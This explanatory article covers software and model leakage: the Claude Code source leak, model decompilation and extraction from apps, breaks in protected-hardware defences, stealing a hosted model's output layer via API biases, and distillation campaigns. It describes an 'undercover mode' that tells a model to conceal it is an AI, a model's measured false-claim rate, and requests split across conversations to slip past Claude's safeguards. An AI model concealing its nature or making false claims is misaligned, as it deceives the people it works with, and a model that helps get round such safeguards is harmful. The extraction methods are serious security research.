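Anthropic called the incident "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", and said it had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, suggested that someone had taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards. Anthropic denied this to Nolan (*Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, 2026). The company withdrew the package and, according to heise online's *Claude Code unintentionally open source* (2026), replaced it with one without source maps. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025.

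Shou did not need to reverse engineer the program, because the package contained the original source code. The leak is therefore poor evidence of how much a decompiler can recover. It shows that a company that ships software has to package it correctly every time.

### What leaked and what stayed private

The leaked code was Claude Code's "harness", the ordinary software that surrounds the model, gives it tools and instructions, and limits what it may do. *Inside Claude Code* describes more than 40 tools, each with its own permission checks, and a memory in three tiers. The program always keeps a short index in the model's context, loads the notes listed in that index only when they are needed, and keeps old transcripts in files that it can search.

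A patient outsider could already have learned much of this. Axios mentions that developers had reverse engineered Claude Code before the leak, prompting a takedown notice from Anthropic. The source map also revealed what minifying removes, such as comments. In one that AkitaOnRails quotes, a developer recorded that 1,279 sessions had each failed at least 50 times in a row to compress a conversation, wasting about 250,000 calls to Anthropic's servers a day. The fix was to stop trying after three failures. Someone reading the minified program might have found that limit, but only the comment explained the reason for it.

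The map also exposed features that were missing from the shipped program. NodeSource counted 44 switches for finished but unreleased features, such as an assistant that keeps working in the background while the user is away. These switches were set to "false" in the public version. AkitaOnRails says that tools reserved for Anthropic's employees were absent from that version because the build process removes code that can never run. A decompiler cannot recover code removed in this way, because the shipped program doesn't contain it.

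Competitors could also read some of Anthropic's internal test results. According to VentureBeat, comments about an unreleased model listed a false-claim rate of 29–30% for its eighth version, up from 16.7% for the fourth. Outsiders also learned of an "undercover mode" for Anthropic staff who use Claude Code on public projects. In this mode, the model has instructions to leave out internal codenames and any mention that it is an AI. The people who run those projects may well want to know when an AI wrote the code they receive.

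The leak included neither Claude's model weights nor Anthropic's training data. According to Live in the Future, Paul Price, founder of the security company Code Wall, told Business Insider that it was "more embarrassing than detrimental". VentureBeat wrote that competitors could now build similar agents with "a fraction of the R&D budget", but gave no cost estimate. Price's view seems more accurate for large AI companies, which have engineers who can build a harness. A small company had more to gain, though it would still need a capable model to use with the harness.

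### Takedowns and rewrites

Copies spread within hours. Anthropic asked GitHub, which hosted many of them, to remove the code under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American law that lets copyright owners demand removal without first going to court. Anthropic claimed in its notice that most of the copies in a network of linked projects infringed to the same extent, so GitHub disabled the whole network of about 8,100. Some were legitimate copies of material that Anthropic itself had published, unrelated to the leak. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that Anthropic soon cut its request to one project and 96 copies and asked GitHub to restore the rest. By then the code was also on decentralised platforms, where no single company could remove it.

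Sigrid Jin, a Korean developer, used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to rebuild the core of Claude Code in Python overnight. The rewrite, Claw-Code, attracted more than 100,000 bookmarks on GitHub. Copyright protects how a program is written but not the general idea behind it, so a rewrite is much harder for Anthropic to remove than a copy.

Engineers who want to imitate a program lawfully sometimes use a "clean room". One team studies the original and writes a description of what it does, and a second team that has never seen the original writes new code from the description. AkitaOnRails points out that Claw-Code does not meet this standard, because its own documentation describes direct study of the leaked source and a comparison against a saved copy. Jenkins thinks Claw-Code is probably a derivative work, but no court has tested the question. Anthropic's own claim also has a weakness, because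 Claude Code reportedly wrote about 90% of its own code, and American copyright law does not protect work that an AI produced without a human author. Claw-Code was still online when Jenkins wrote at the end of April.

Outsiders can turn leaked source code into a working alternative in about a day, with an AI writing most of it. Starting from a binary is harder because the AI has to supply the names and comments that compiling removed.

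### How well language models read binaries

A conventional decompiler cannot determine what `param_1` means. A language model has processed many training schedules, so it could probably rename the variable `step`, call the function something like `learning_rate`, and add a comment about keeping training stable. Even if the comment were right, it would be a guess, and it would not mention the run in March.

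Researchers measure this ability by compiling functions whose source they have, asking a model to reconstruct them, and running the results on test inputs. In *Idioms* (2025), Luke Dramko, Claire Le Goues and Edward Schwartz reported that their model got 54.4% of functions right on ExeBench, a collection of C functions with tests, compared with 46.3% for LLM4Decompile, an earlier specialised model. A reconstruction can pass those tests and still use different names from the original or fail on untested inputs.

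Scores like these are also a poor guide to performance on whole programs. If a task needed ten such functions and errors were independent, a model that got each function right 54.4% of the time would get all ten right in about 0.2% of attempts (0.544¹⁰ ≈ 0.002). Errors are unlikely to be independent, though, and a model that can run its reconstruction and compare it with the binary may be able to correct them. The score is best read as a measure of one unaided attempt by a small 2025 system.

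AI developers have since made larger claims. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said that the model was extremely capable at reconstructing plausible source code from binaries without names, and that it had used the model to look for flaws in closed-source software. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the claim, and "plausible" is a weaker standard than passing a test. But a rough reconstruction may be enough for finding flaws, since an attacker doesn't need the original variable names.

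In *Closed source also has similar problems*, a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, nim-nim (2026) cautions that the job is not as simple as pointing an AI agent at a disassembler, a tool that lists a binary's instructions. But the commenter expects that the method will have worked for some time before anyone proves it in public. Companies hoping to sell to intelligence agencies have reason to keep quiet, and publishing an attack on a proprietary product is legally riskier than publishing one on open-source software. Sceptics could also say that the model had seen the source code during training. That objection applies to research benchmarks too, since many of their functions come from public projects. The comment offers no data, but its argument is a good reason not to be reassured by a shortage of public demonstrations.

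### Whether public bodies should hide their code

nim-nim was taking part in an argument about Britain's National Health Service. The British government's service standard tells public services to make their new source code open, so that other teams can reuse it and outsiders can check it. In spring 2026 the technologist Terence Eden objected to the closing of NHS code repositories in an article that LWN listed under the heading "NHS goes to war against open source". The wider dispute was over whether public bodies should keep publishing code now that AI models can search it for flaws.

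Closing a repository makes some attacks harder. A model can search readable source code more easily than a binary, and the names and comments indicate what the programmers intended. If the software runs only on a hospital's servers, an attacker who loses access to the source has no binary to examine and has to probe the live system from outside. This is the strongest argument for closing a repository, and it applies mainly to new code that nobody has copied.

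Keeping source code private helps much less for an app on patients' phones, because anyone can download the binary. It helps even less for the JavaScript in a web page, which every visitor's browser receives. Many programs also rely on open-source libraries, whose code stays public even if a hospital keeps its own private.

Code that has been public for years may already be on other people's computers. *Inside Claude Code* reports that more than 40,000 copies of the leaked source existed by the time Anthropic acted, even though Anthropic had lawyers and a strong reason to hurry. If an NHS team makes an old repository private, honest outsiders can no longer read the current version and report mistakes, but anyone who saved a copy can still search it.

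In May 2017 the WannaCry worm disrupted about a third of England's NHS trusts through a flaw in Windows, whose source code Microsoft keeps private. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. The attack shows that installing fixes promptly can matter more than whether attackers can read the code, though it doesn't prove that Windows would have been safer with its source code public.

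The Claude Code leak is a more direct, though brief, test of what happens when hidden source becomes public. VentureBeat warned that attackers could now design malicious projects to get past the tool's permission checks, and Trend Micro listed the discovery of new flaws as a longer-term risk. The attacks that Trend Micro documented in the first 24 hours were simpler and did not need the real source. Criminals posted fake copies of the "leaked" code containing programs that steal passwords, and relied on curious people to download them.

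Relying on concealment alone, which engineers call security by obscurity, leaves every flaw in place for anyone who gets a copy of the code. Hiding new server code can still be worthwhile if its owners use the time to search it for flaws with the same AI models that attackers have, and fix what they find. Owners of apps and web pages have to assume that attackers can search the shipped program as soon as it is released.

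## What a model shipped to users' devices reveals

Phone keyboards, photo editors and banking apps often run a trained model on the phone itself. This lets the app work offline, keeps the user's data on the device and saves the developer the cost of servers, but it also puts a copy of the weights on every user's phone. Some developers ship the model as an ordinary file, some encrypt the file, and some compile the whole network into machine code. This choice largely determines how much work it takes to copy the model, which is almost none for an ordinary file.

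### Ordinary files

A model file usually holds both the architecture and the weights, in a format that a free software library can load. An Android app is a compressed archive, so anyone can unpack it, take out the model file and open it with the same library the app uses, without needing a decompiler.

In *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), Sun, Sun and colleagues measured how often developers left the models in their apps unencrypted. They collected 46,753 Android apps: new and trending ones from Google Play, and recently updated ones from two Chinese stores, Tencent My App and 360 Mobile Assistant. Their software searched each app for machine-learning libraries and for files that looked like models. It then tested for encryption by calculating each file's entropy, *H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the share of the file's bytes with value *i*. A byte has 256 possible values, so the entropy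 can't exceed log₂ 256 = 8. Encryption makes all the values about equally common, which brings the entropy close to 8, and the team used 7.99 as its threshold for an encrypted file. Unencrypted model files typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5.

The search found on-device models in 1,468 apps, 602 of which (41%) left their models unprotected. That share depends heavily on 360 Mobile Assistant, the store that supplied 1,131 of the apps. On Google Play, only 26% of the apps with models protected them. The figures are six years old and cover selected apps from three stores, so they are more useful as history than as a measure of today's apps.

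### Encrypted files

Encryption protects a model on its way to the phone and in storage, but the app has to decrypt the weights before using them, because a phone can't do ordinary multiplication on encrypted numbers. Methods for calculating on encrypted data exist, but *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes them as often too slow for a language model that has to answer quickly. A readable copy of the weights therefore ends up in the memory of a phone that the user controls.

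Sun's team ran apps with encrypted models on its own devices and looked for the decrypted weights in memory. The researchers kept the method simple to represent an attacker with some knowledge but no exceptional skill. They report that they recovered models from 66% of the protected apps, and that the 18 distinct models they recovered were in use in 347 apps, or 43% of all the apps with protected models. The two percentages can't have the same base, so the 66% presumably refers to the apps that the team ran.

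A few developers had added more protection, such as encrypting a model several times or encrypting the app's code as well. The team still recovered those models, because an app has to remove every layer of encryption before it can run the model.

A few models could affect many apps because developers often buy a model from a specialist company. The most widely shared encrypted model, found in 81 apps, was a liveness check, which tests whether the camera is pointing at a living person or at something like a photograph. A leak of such a model exposes every app that relies on it. Sun and colleagues also found 60 cases in which different companies' apps used the same model licence, including one licence shared by 12 companies. They took this as a sign that some companies were probably already using the models illegally.

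### Gemini Nano and Apple's on-device models

Gemini Nano is a small language model from Google that the Chrome browser downloads when a website first calls one of the browser's AI functions, such as text summarisation. According to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025), Chrome tests the computer's graphics chip to pick a suitable version, such as one with 4 billion or 2 billion weights. For some functions, such as proofreading, it also downloads a small set of corrections to the weights. These corrections work like the *BA* tables that people use to fine-tune open-weight models.

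Google keeps some control over the copy in the browser. Chrome replaces the entire model when a new version comes out. It deletes the model if the disk is nearly full, if an employer's policy turns the feature off, or if the user hasn't met the conditions for it for 30 days. But Chrome manages only its own copy. On Hugging Face, a page called *gemini nano extracted from chrome* offers a model that its uploader says came from the browser. The uploader also reports that it loads in MediaPipe, a Google library for running models on devices. The uploader's word is the only evidence of where the file came from, but the claim is easy to believe because Chrome puts the weights on the user's disk.

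Reposting the model on Hugging Face probably adds little to anyone's ability to do harm, because several developers already publish open-weight models of this size or larger. But Google can't update the copies people download there, just as developers can't update downloaded copies of open-weight models.

Apple is putting a much larger model on its devices. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Introducing the Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models*, quotes Apple's description of five models it built with Google for iOS 27 and macOS 27. Two run on the device. One has 3 billion weights and uses all of them for every request. The other has 20 billion, too many for the device's working memory, so the full model stays in flash storage and the device loads only the parts suited to each prompt. At four bits per weight, a common level of compression for phones, 20 billion weights would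 fill 10 gigabytes.

An attacker who read the whole model from storage, and decrypted it if necessary, would have all 20 billion weights. One who captured the device's memory during a single request, as in the 2020 experiments, would get only the parts loaded at the time. Apple's other three models, including the one it uses for complex reasoning and for tasks in which a model operates other software, run on servers, so they can't be copied from a phone.

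### Models compiled into machine code

A developer can also use a deep-learning compiler to turn the network's architecture and weights into machine code that performs only that network's calculations. This often makes the model run faster. The compiled program has no list of layers. Someone who opens it in an ordinary decompiler finds dozens or hundreds of unnamed functions full of arithmetic, along with many numbers.

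*Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool called BTD that turns such a program back into a network. BTD looks for operators, the mathematical operations that make up a network. One common operator, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. Another, convolution, slides a small window of weights across an image, multiplying the weights by the numbers beneath them at each position and adding up the results.

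BTD first identifies which operator, or combination of operators, each function carries out. It does this with a small neural network, which the researchers trained on functions from models they had compiled themselves, so they knew the right answers.

BTD then runs the program and records where in memory each function reads its input and writes its output. If one function writes to the memory that another reads from, their operators are connected. The program's input can be a meaningless image, as long as it has the right format.

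BTD must still find each layer's size and weights. It traces the arithmetic behind one output number and reduces it to a formula. Suppose the formula multiplies four weights by four numbers from a greyscale image, which lie 0, 4, 12 and 16 bytes from the image's start. Each number takes four bytes, so these are the first, second, fourth and fifth numbers in the image. They form two adjacent pairs with one number between them, the pattern a 2 × 2 window covers on an image three numbers wide. If the function reads 32 weights in total, the layer must have 32 / (2 × 2) = 8 such windows. Once it has the layout, BTD can copy the weights out of memory and put them in the right places.

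Decompiling a trained network can work better than decompiling an ordinary program because the network has no comments or meaningful variable names to lose. Compilers may merge a convolution with the ReLU that follows it, or store the weights in a different order, but the program still has to compute the same sums and, for the ReLU, take the larger of *x* and zero. An ordinary program can also contain instructions that rarely run. For example, someone who watched the training schedule in the previous section at update 500 would not see it print "warm-up finished". The networks that BTD handles perform the same operations whatever the input, so one run is enough to observe them all.

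Liu's team tested BTD on 65 programs it had compiled from seven image models and one text model, using eight versions of three compilers. The whole set took 60 hours, or about 55 minutes per program. BTD described 59 of the networks correctly, and the team says experienced users could quickly fix three of the other six.

VGG16, an image classifier, has about 138 million weights. BTD recovered them with an error rate below 0.1% from a program compiled with TVM, and with no errors from one compiled with Glow. For ResNet18, another image classifier, it failed to recover about 73,000 of 11.7 million weights (0.6%) because TVM had stored them in an unusual order. These errors made the rebuilt model behave differently from the original. The researchers corrected the rebuilt model using the original weights, which an attacker would not have. The other image models, when rebuilt and compiled again,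 gave the same labels as the originals on 100 test images, with practically the same confidence.

### A dispute over the tests

Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroDeX*, found that Liu's team had tested the first stage of BTD partly on data used to train it. About 57.9% of the training data for TVM, and 18.3% for Glow, also appeared in the test data. Liu's team had kept its test models out of the training set, but different networks can contain identical layers, which may explain the overlap. When Li's team removed the duplicates and retrained BTD, its average accuracy at naming operators was between 55% and 80%, depending on the compiler version and settings, compared with the nearly 100% that Liu's team had reported.

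The later stages of BTD worked better. Once Li's team had corrected the misnamed operators, BTD rebuilt all the models. The criticism suggests that BTD needs more human help with an unfamiliar program than its makers reported, though the network is still recoverable.

NeuroDeX, the tool Li's team built, uses a general-purpose language model to name many of the operators. An ordinary decompiler first turns each function into readable code, and the language model, GPT-4o in most of the tests, then identifies what the code calculates. Constants provide clues. For example, a function that repeatedly multiplies by 0.020408, which is 1/49, is probably averaging the numbers in a 7 × 7 window. GPT-4o sometimes misinterpreted these constants. It took 0.00591716, which is 1/169, to mean a window 17 numbers wide instead of 13.

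The team tested NeuroDeX on 96 programs made from 12 models, including some for the type of processor found in most phones. It recovered nearly identical models from 88 of them, after the researchers fixed occasional errors. It was also faster than BTD. For ResNet18 compiled with Glow, NeuroDeX took about two minutes to identify the operators and their settings, while BTD took about 40.

The other eight programs contained quantised models, in which the compiler had replaced each weight with a small whole number to save space and time. A weight *w* becomes *q* = round(*w* / *s*), where *s* is a scale. If *s* is 0.01, a weight of 0.3742 becomes 37, and multiplying 37 by *s* gives 0.37. Nobody can recover the missing digits from the program. The compiler may also merge the scale with other multiplications, which makes it hard to identify. In those cases NeuroDeX keeps the weights it has recovered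 and estimates the missing scales by training on the program's outputs for a set of images.

On average, the recovered models' first choice among 1,000 categories matched that of the quantised originals for 72% of test images. The worst result was 26.4%. For comparison, the researchers trained networks with the right architecture from scratch on the same 5,000 images NeuroDeX had used. The best of these matched the original on only 0.6% of the test images, so most of the recovered models' ability came from weights in the programs.

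These experiments mostly used small image models. Even VGG16 has only about a thirtieth as many weights as the larger version of Gemini Nano. Both teams used standard compilers, and neither tested deliberately scrambled code, which could defeat parts of both tools. Li and colleagues know of no mature way to compile a large language model into a stand-alone program for a phone. Software for running language models usually loads the weights from separate files, so developers who ship these models are more likely to face the problems of ordinary and encrypted files.

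### Uses for a copy

A competitor with a working copy can avoid paying for a licence or for the research behind the model. Sun's team estimated that the losses could reach millions of dollars, depending on the app's revenue and what the model had cost to make. A copy can be useful even if it reveals little about the model's design. NeuroDeX mentions another tool, DeMistify, which automatically extracts models from apps, along with the code needed to use them, and ran 82.73% of the models.

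A copy also makes it easier to fool the original. An adversarial example is an input altered, often very slightly, so that a model gives the wrong answer. An attacker who can only run the app has to try many changes and observe the results, but one who has the weights can calculate ∂*L*/∂*x*, which shows how the error *L* responds to each part of the input *x*, and change the parts that affect the error most. With recovered models, Liu's team generated 151.4 times as many adversarial examples in 20 minutes as it did without them. An attacker could, for example, practise on a private copy of a bank's liveness check without the bank seeing any failed attempts.

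*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers on attacks against on-device models and defences for them. About half of the proposed defences dealt with theft of the developer's intellectual property, but only about a quarter of the attack papers did. About a third of the attack papers covered adversarial attacks, but the review found no defence paper that addressed them. Developers therefore have more research on how to prevent copying than on how to limit what an attacker can do with a copy.

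Recovered models have honest uses too. A company that has lost the original files for an old model can recover it from a compiled program, then repair it or move it to new hardware. Liu's team moved several recovered models from ordinary processors to graphics chips. Outside researchers could also use a recovered copy to check a developer's claims, such as whether a face-recognition model works equally well for people of different ages, although the app's licence may forbid this.

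### Keeping the weights inside protected hardware

A trusted execution environment is a part of a chip and its memory that the main operating system cannot read. The developer ships an encrypted model, and only software inside the protected area decrypts and runs it. The phone's owner can use the model but can't find its weights in ordinary memory, where Sun's team had looked. Many phones already have a protected area based on Arm TrustZone.

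Phone makers designed these protected areas for small jobs that need far less memory than a language model. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights on a development board. At one byte per weight, the model needs about 8 gigabytes, while ordinary smartphones have 24 gigabytes at most. Reserving that much memory permanently would leave too little for other apps. Claiming it only when needed added 11.6 seconds before the model could start, because the system had to clear the memory, load the file and decrypt it. The protected area also couldn't use the board's AI accelerator, and without it the model took 164 seconds to process a 512-token prompt.

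TZ-LLM reduces both delays. A network uses its layers in a fixed order, so the system can decrypt the later layers while the earlier ones are running. It also lets the protected area share the accelerator with the rest of the device. TZ-LLM took on average 5.2% to 28.3% longer to begin its answer than a similar system that left the model unprotected, depending on the model and the task. It then produced text 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly.

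Many users would hardly notice a slowdown of that size. But the protection has limits. Wang and colleagues assume that the hardware and the software inside the protected area work as intended. They leave out side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing or power use, and attackers who read the memory chips directly. TrustZone does not encrypt the contents of those chips. A phone's owner has the device in hand and can try both kinds of attack with enough skill and equipment.

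### Disguising the weights

Other designs do only the lighter calculations inside the protected area and leave the heavy multiplication to an ordinary graphics chip. The device's owner can observe that chip, so the protected area has to disguise the weights first. Suppose *X* is the data and *W* is a table of weights. The protected area adds a secret table *R* to the weights and sends the chip *W* + *R*. The chip returns *X*(*W* + *R*) = *XW* + *XR*, and the protected area subtracts *XR* to get *XW*.

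If every number in *R* is random, the disguise is strong, but calculating *XR* takes as much work as calculating *XW*, so the protected area might as well have done the original multiplication. Practical designs therefore use disguises that take less computation. They may shuffle the columns of the table into a secret order, multiply each column by a secret number, or add noise with a simple structure.

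*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness shared by several of these designs, including three that appeared at leading conferences in 2025. The researchers studied the common case in which a developer fine-tunes a public model on private data. The disguises left enough of the original pattern for the researchers to compare it with the public model and build a close imitation of the private one. The attack depends on knowing which public model the developer started from, so the result may not apply to a model that a company trained from scratch.

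The same team proposed a stronger disguise, which on average reduced the imitation's accuracy to about what an attacker could achieve just by querying the model. But they tested it only against the attack they already had, and they do not claim it would withstand every attack.

Saini's team broke a different design, without using a public version of the model. In this design, the graphics chip holds the weights in a secret order, and the protected area adds noise to the data it sends so that nobody can work out the order. Calculating the effect of new noise for each request would be too slow, so the protected area prepares a small set of noise patterns in advance and mixes them in new proportions each time. Because the patterns are reused, someone who observes enough requests can separate the noise from the data. The researchers recovered the secrets of one layer of an 8-billion-weight Llama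 3 model in about six minutes, and they report that the attack also works on models with 405 billion weights. They assumed that the protected hardware was perfect.

In both cases, the steps that designers took to save time gave attackers something to exploit. Zhou and colleagues exclude some newer graphics chips, such as NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell series, from their study because these chips can protect the calculations themselves. Those chips could help a company that installs its model in a customer's data centre, but they do little for one that ships a model on a phone.

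### What a recovered model leaves out

Recovering every weight in a model gives someone much the same access as downloading an open-weight model. They still lack the training data and the recipe, but the weights can make it easier to test whether a particular record was in the data.

The architecture is the main part of the method that a copy reveals. A competitor can see how many layers the network has, how large they are and how they connect, and can use the same design in a new model. The competitor gains little from this if the developer started from a published architecture, as many do, but a company that invented an unusual architecture has more to lose.

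The person who posted Gemini Nano on Hugging Face had trouble working out what kind of model it was. They first described it as a base model that wouldn't be very coherent, and later added that it seemed to have had some training in following instructions. The download also included an adapter, a separate set of corrections to the weights, but the uploader could no longer tell what it was for. Google's engineers could presumably have answered these questions from their records.

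A small model may also get some of its ability from a larger one. Google said in 2023 that it had distilled the first Gemini Nano models from larger Gemini models, meaning that it trained the small models on the larger ones' outputs. Someone who copies Gemini Nano gets whatever it learned this way, but not the larger models. At two bytes per weight, a model with 4 billion weights takes up 8 gigabytes and one with 400 billion takes up 800, and nobody can reconstruct the larger file from the smaller one.

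The 2012 remark that a distributed binary is a "guaranteed leak" is therefore closer to the truth for a model's abilities than for the method that produced them. Suppose a company copies a rival's model for reading bank cards. It can use the model in its own app straight away and fine-tune it on new pictures. When banks introduce a card design that the model can't read, the rival can train a replacement using all its original pictures and a training method that it knows works. The company that copied the model has to collect pictures and develop its own method, or wait for the rival's next version and copy that.

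## What a hosted model reveals through its answers

When a company hosts its bank-card-reading model on its own servers, customers send in a picture and get back a card number. The weights stay with the company unless someone steals them, but every answer reveals something about the model. Researchers have calculated some of a hosted model's weights from its answers, and competitors can use answers to train an imitation.

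### What the developer controls

Shevlane (2022) points out in *Structured Access* that a model is both information and a tool. It is a file that people can inspect, copy and pass on, and it can also do tasks such as writing an essay or sorting social media posts. A host lets people use the model but keeps the file.

Publishing most of a model and holding back one piece works much less well than hosting it. Researchers at Microsoft worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they released it without the last piece of code needed to generate its replies. The chatbot didn't work without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it for anything.

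A host can allow some uses of a model and forbid others. When OpenAI offered GPT-3 to approved customers, it allowed them to extract keywords from a passage, banned spam, and decided case by case on uses such as writing social media posts. OpenAI could see what customers sent, block those who broke the rules, and change the rules later.

Monitoring catches only the misuse that the host recognises. unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026) summarises Anthropic's report on misuse of its Claude models. A group in northern Yemen had used Claude to write guidance and flight-control code for missiles, splitting the work across separate conversations so that no single request showed the whole plan. Anthropic's safeguards blocked some requests and missed others. The company found no evidence that the group had built a working weapon.

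Blocking a customer also doesn't undo work the model has already done. The same report covers a consultant in Mali who used Claude to build a surveillance system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on a local model, so it kept working after Anthropic closed his account.

### Working out a model's width from its scores

A language model writes one token at a time. To choose each one, it scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The last step in calculating the scores is a multiplication, *l* = *Wh*. Here *h* is a list of *d* numbers that represents the text so far, *W* is a table of weights with *d* columns and *V* rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, and *l* is the list of scores. The number *d*, called the model's width, is usually much smaller than *V*. In the smallest LLaMA model, *d* is 4,096 and *V* is 32,000.

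The table *W* is the same for every prompt and only *h* changes, so each list of scores is a mixture of the same *d* columns, in proportions set by *h*. Lists are independent if none of them is a mixture of the others. The number of independent lists, called the rank, can't exceed *d*, however many prompts someone tries.

Suppose a tiny model has a vocabulary of five words and a width of two.

| Word | *W*, column 1 | *W*, column 2 | Prompt A, *h* = (1, 2) | Prompt B, *h* = (3, 1) | Prompt C, *h* = (2, −1) |
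|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| dog | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| sat | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| ran | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| the | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

The score of "ran" for prompt A, for example, is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. An outsider sees only the scores in the last three columns. The lists for A and B are independent, because neither is a multiple of the other. The list for C is just the list for B minus the list for A. Any further prompt would also give a mixture of the lists for A and B, so the outsider can conclude that *d* = 2 without seeing *W* or *h*.

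The outsider can also learn a good deal about *W* from the scores. The first column of *W* is (2B − A) / 5, but the outsider cannot know that this is the right mixture, because the scores would have been the same if the developer had doubled every number in that column and halved the first number in every *h*. The outsider can therefore recover *W* only up to multiplication by an unknown *d* × *d* table.

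Computers round their arithmetic, so the lists from a real model never fit the pattern perfectly. The outsider measures how much the lists vary in each independent direction and looks for a sharp drop, beyond which the variation is only rounding error.

### Stealing a layer for a few dollars

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, first tried this on six open models whose widths they knew. For five of them, their estimate was within one of the true width. For GPT-2 Small they got 757, and found that the model used only that many of its 768 dimensions.

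Hosted models were harder because no company they knew of gave customers the full list of scores. OpenAI's API returned the logarithms of the probabilities of the five likeliest tokens. It also let customers add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens, a feature meant for steering the output. Together these were enough. Suppose the likeliest token has score *z*₁ and an attacker wants the score *z*₂ of an unlikely one. The attacker adds a large bias *B* to the unlikely token, which brings it into the top five, and reads off the two log-probabilities, *y*₁ and *y*₂. Converting scores to log-probabilities subtracts the same amount from each of them, so the difference between the scores survives:

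*z*₂ − *z*₁ = *y*₂ − *y*₁ − *B*

If *B* is 20 and the API returns −1.5 for the originally most likely token and −0.5 for the other, the second token's original score was 19 below the first's. Each query can reveal four scores, so a full list for a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 queries. An attacker who wants only the width needs slightly more than *d* scores from each list.

With OpenAI's permission, the team attacked five models available in January 2024. Finding the widths of ada (1,024), babbage (2,048) and babbage-002 (1,536) cost one or two dollars each. The team also recovered the complete table *W*, up to the unknown multiplication, for ada at $4 and babbage at $12. Finding the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800. The team estimated that recovering their full tables would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do so. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were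 correct.

This was the first time anyone had extracted precise information about the weights of a deployed language model of this kind, but it covered only a small part of the model. In the 7-billion-weight LLaMA, the equivalent table holds about 131 million weights (4,096 × 32,000), roughly 2% of the model. The earlier layers don't reduce to a single multiplication, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover their weights. The width is a clue to a model's total size, which companies often keep secret, but the team knew of no immediate practical harm from learning the width.

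OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response, to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues do not give the details, but they list several possible defences. A host could remove the bias feature, replace it with a list of forbidden tokens, or refuse requests that use biases and log-probabilities together. Refusing those requests would make the attack about ten times as expensive without stopping it. An attacker who sees no probabilities can still raise a token's bias until the model chooses it, and the bias needed equals the gap between that token's score and the top score. The team's best method of this kind took 3.7 queries per score, compared with 0.25 for the method that used log-probabilities.

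Finlayson and colleagues independently found the same weakness at about the same time, so keeping it secret would probably not have protected the companies for long.

### Training a second model on the answers

A competitor usually wants a model's abilities more than its exact weights, and ordinary text answers are enough to copy those abilities. In distillation, the competitor picks an ability, such as debugging code, and writes or generates many prompts that call for it. It sends them to the hosted model (the teacher), saves the answers and throws out the bad ones. It then trains its own model (the student) to give the same answers to the same prompts.

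The training works like ordinary fine-tuning. The student predicts the teacher's answer one token at a time, and its error is *L* = −Σ log *p*ₜ, where *p*ₜ is the probability it gave to the token the teacher wrote at position *t*. If the teacher wrote "integer" and the student gave it a probability of 0.1, the word adds 2.3 to the error. Once training has raised the probability to 0.6, the word adds only 0.5.

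Buying the answers is cheap. At $15 per million tokens, a million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $15,000.

A final answer doesn't show the student how to reach it, so distillers also try to collect the teacher's reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek gave Claude completed answers and asked it to imagine the reasoning behind them and write it out step by step. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, and the grades could then serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. In that case the student learns from its own attempts, and the teacher only grades them.

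The student learns some of the teacher's behaviour on the kinds of prompt the competitor sent. It doesn't receive the teacher's weights, architecture or training data, and can differ from it in size and design. Behaviour the competitor never prompted may not carry over, including refusals. For example, a student trained only on programming answers has few examples to learn from of the teacher declining to help with a weapon. Anthropic warns that models distilled without permission are unlikely to keep its safeguards, though competitors could add their own.

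Companies routinely distil their own models, as Google did for Gemini Nano. The dispute is over distilling someone else's model in breach of its terms of service.

### The campaigns that American companies allege

OpenAI accused DeepSeek in 2025 of distilling its models, after DeepSeek released R1, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). OpenAI repeated the charge in a February 2026 letter to a US House committee. In the letter, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI said that Chinese developers had moved beyond collecting reasoning and now combined generated data, large-scale cleaning and training on preferences between answers.

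Later that month, Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said the exchanges came through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers that spread the requests over many accounts. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic saw variations of harmless-looking prompts, such as one asking Claude to act as a careful data analyst, arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

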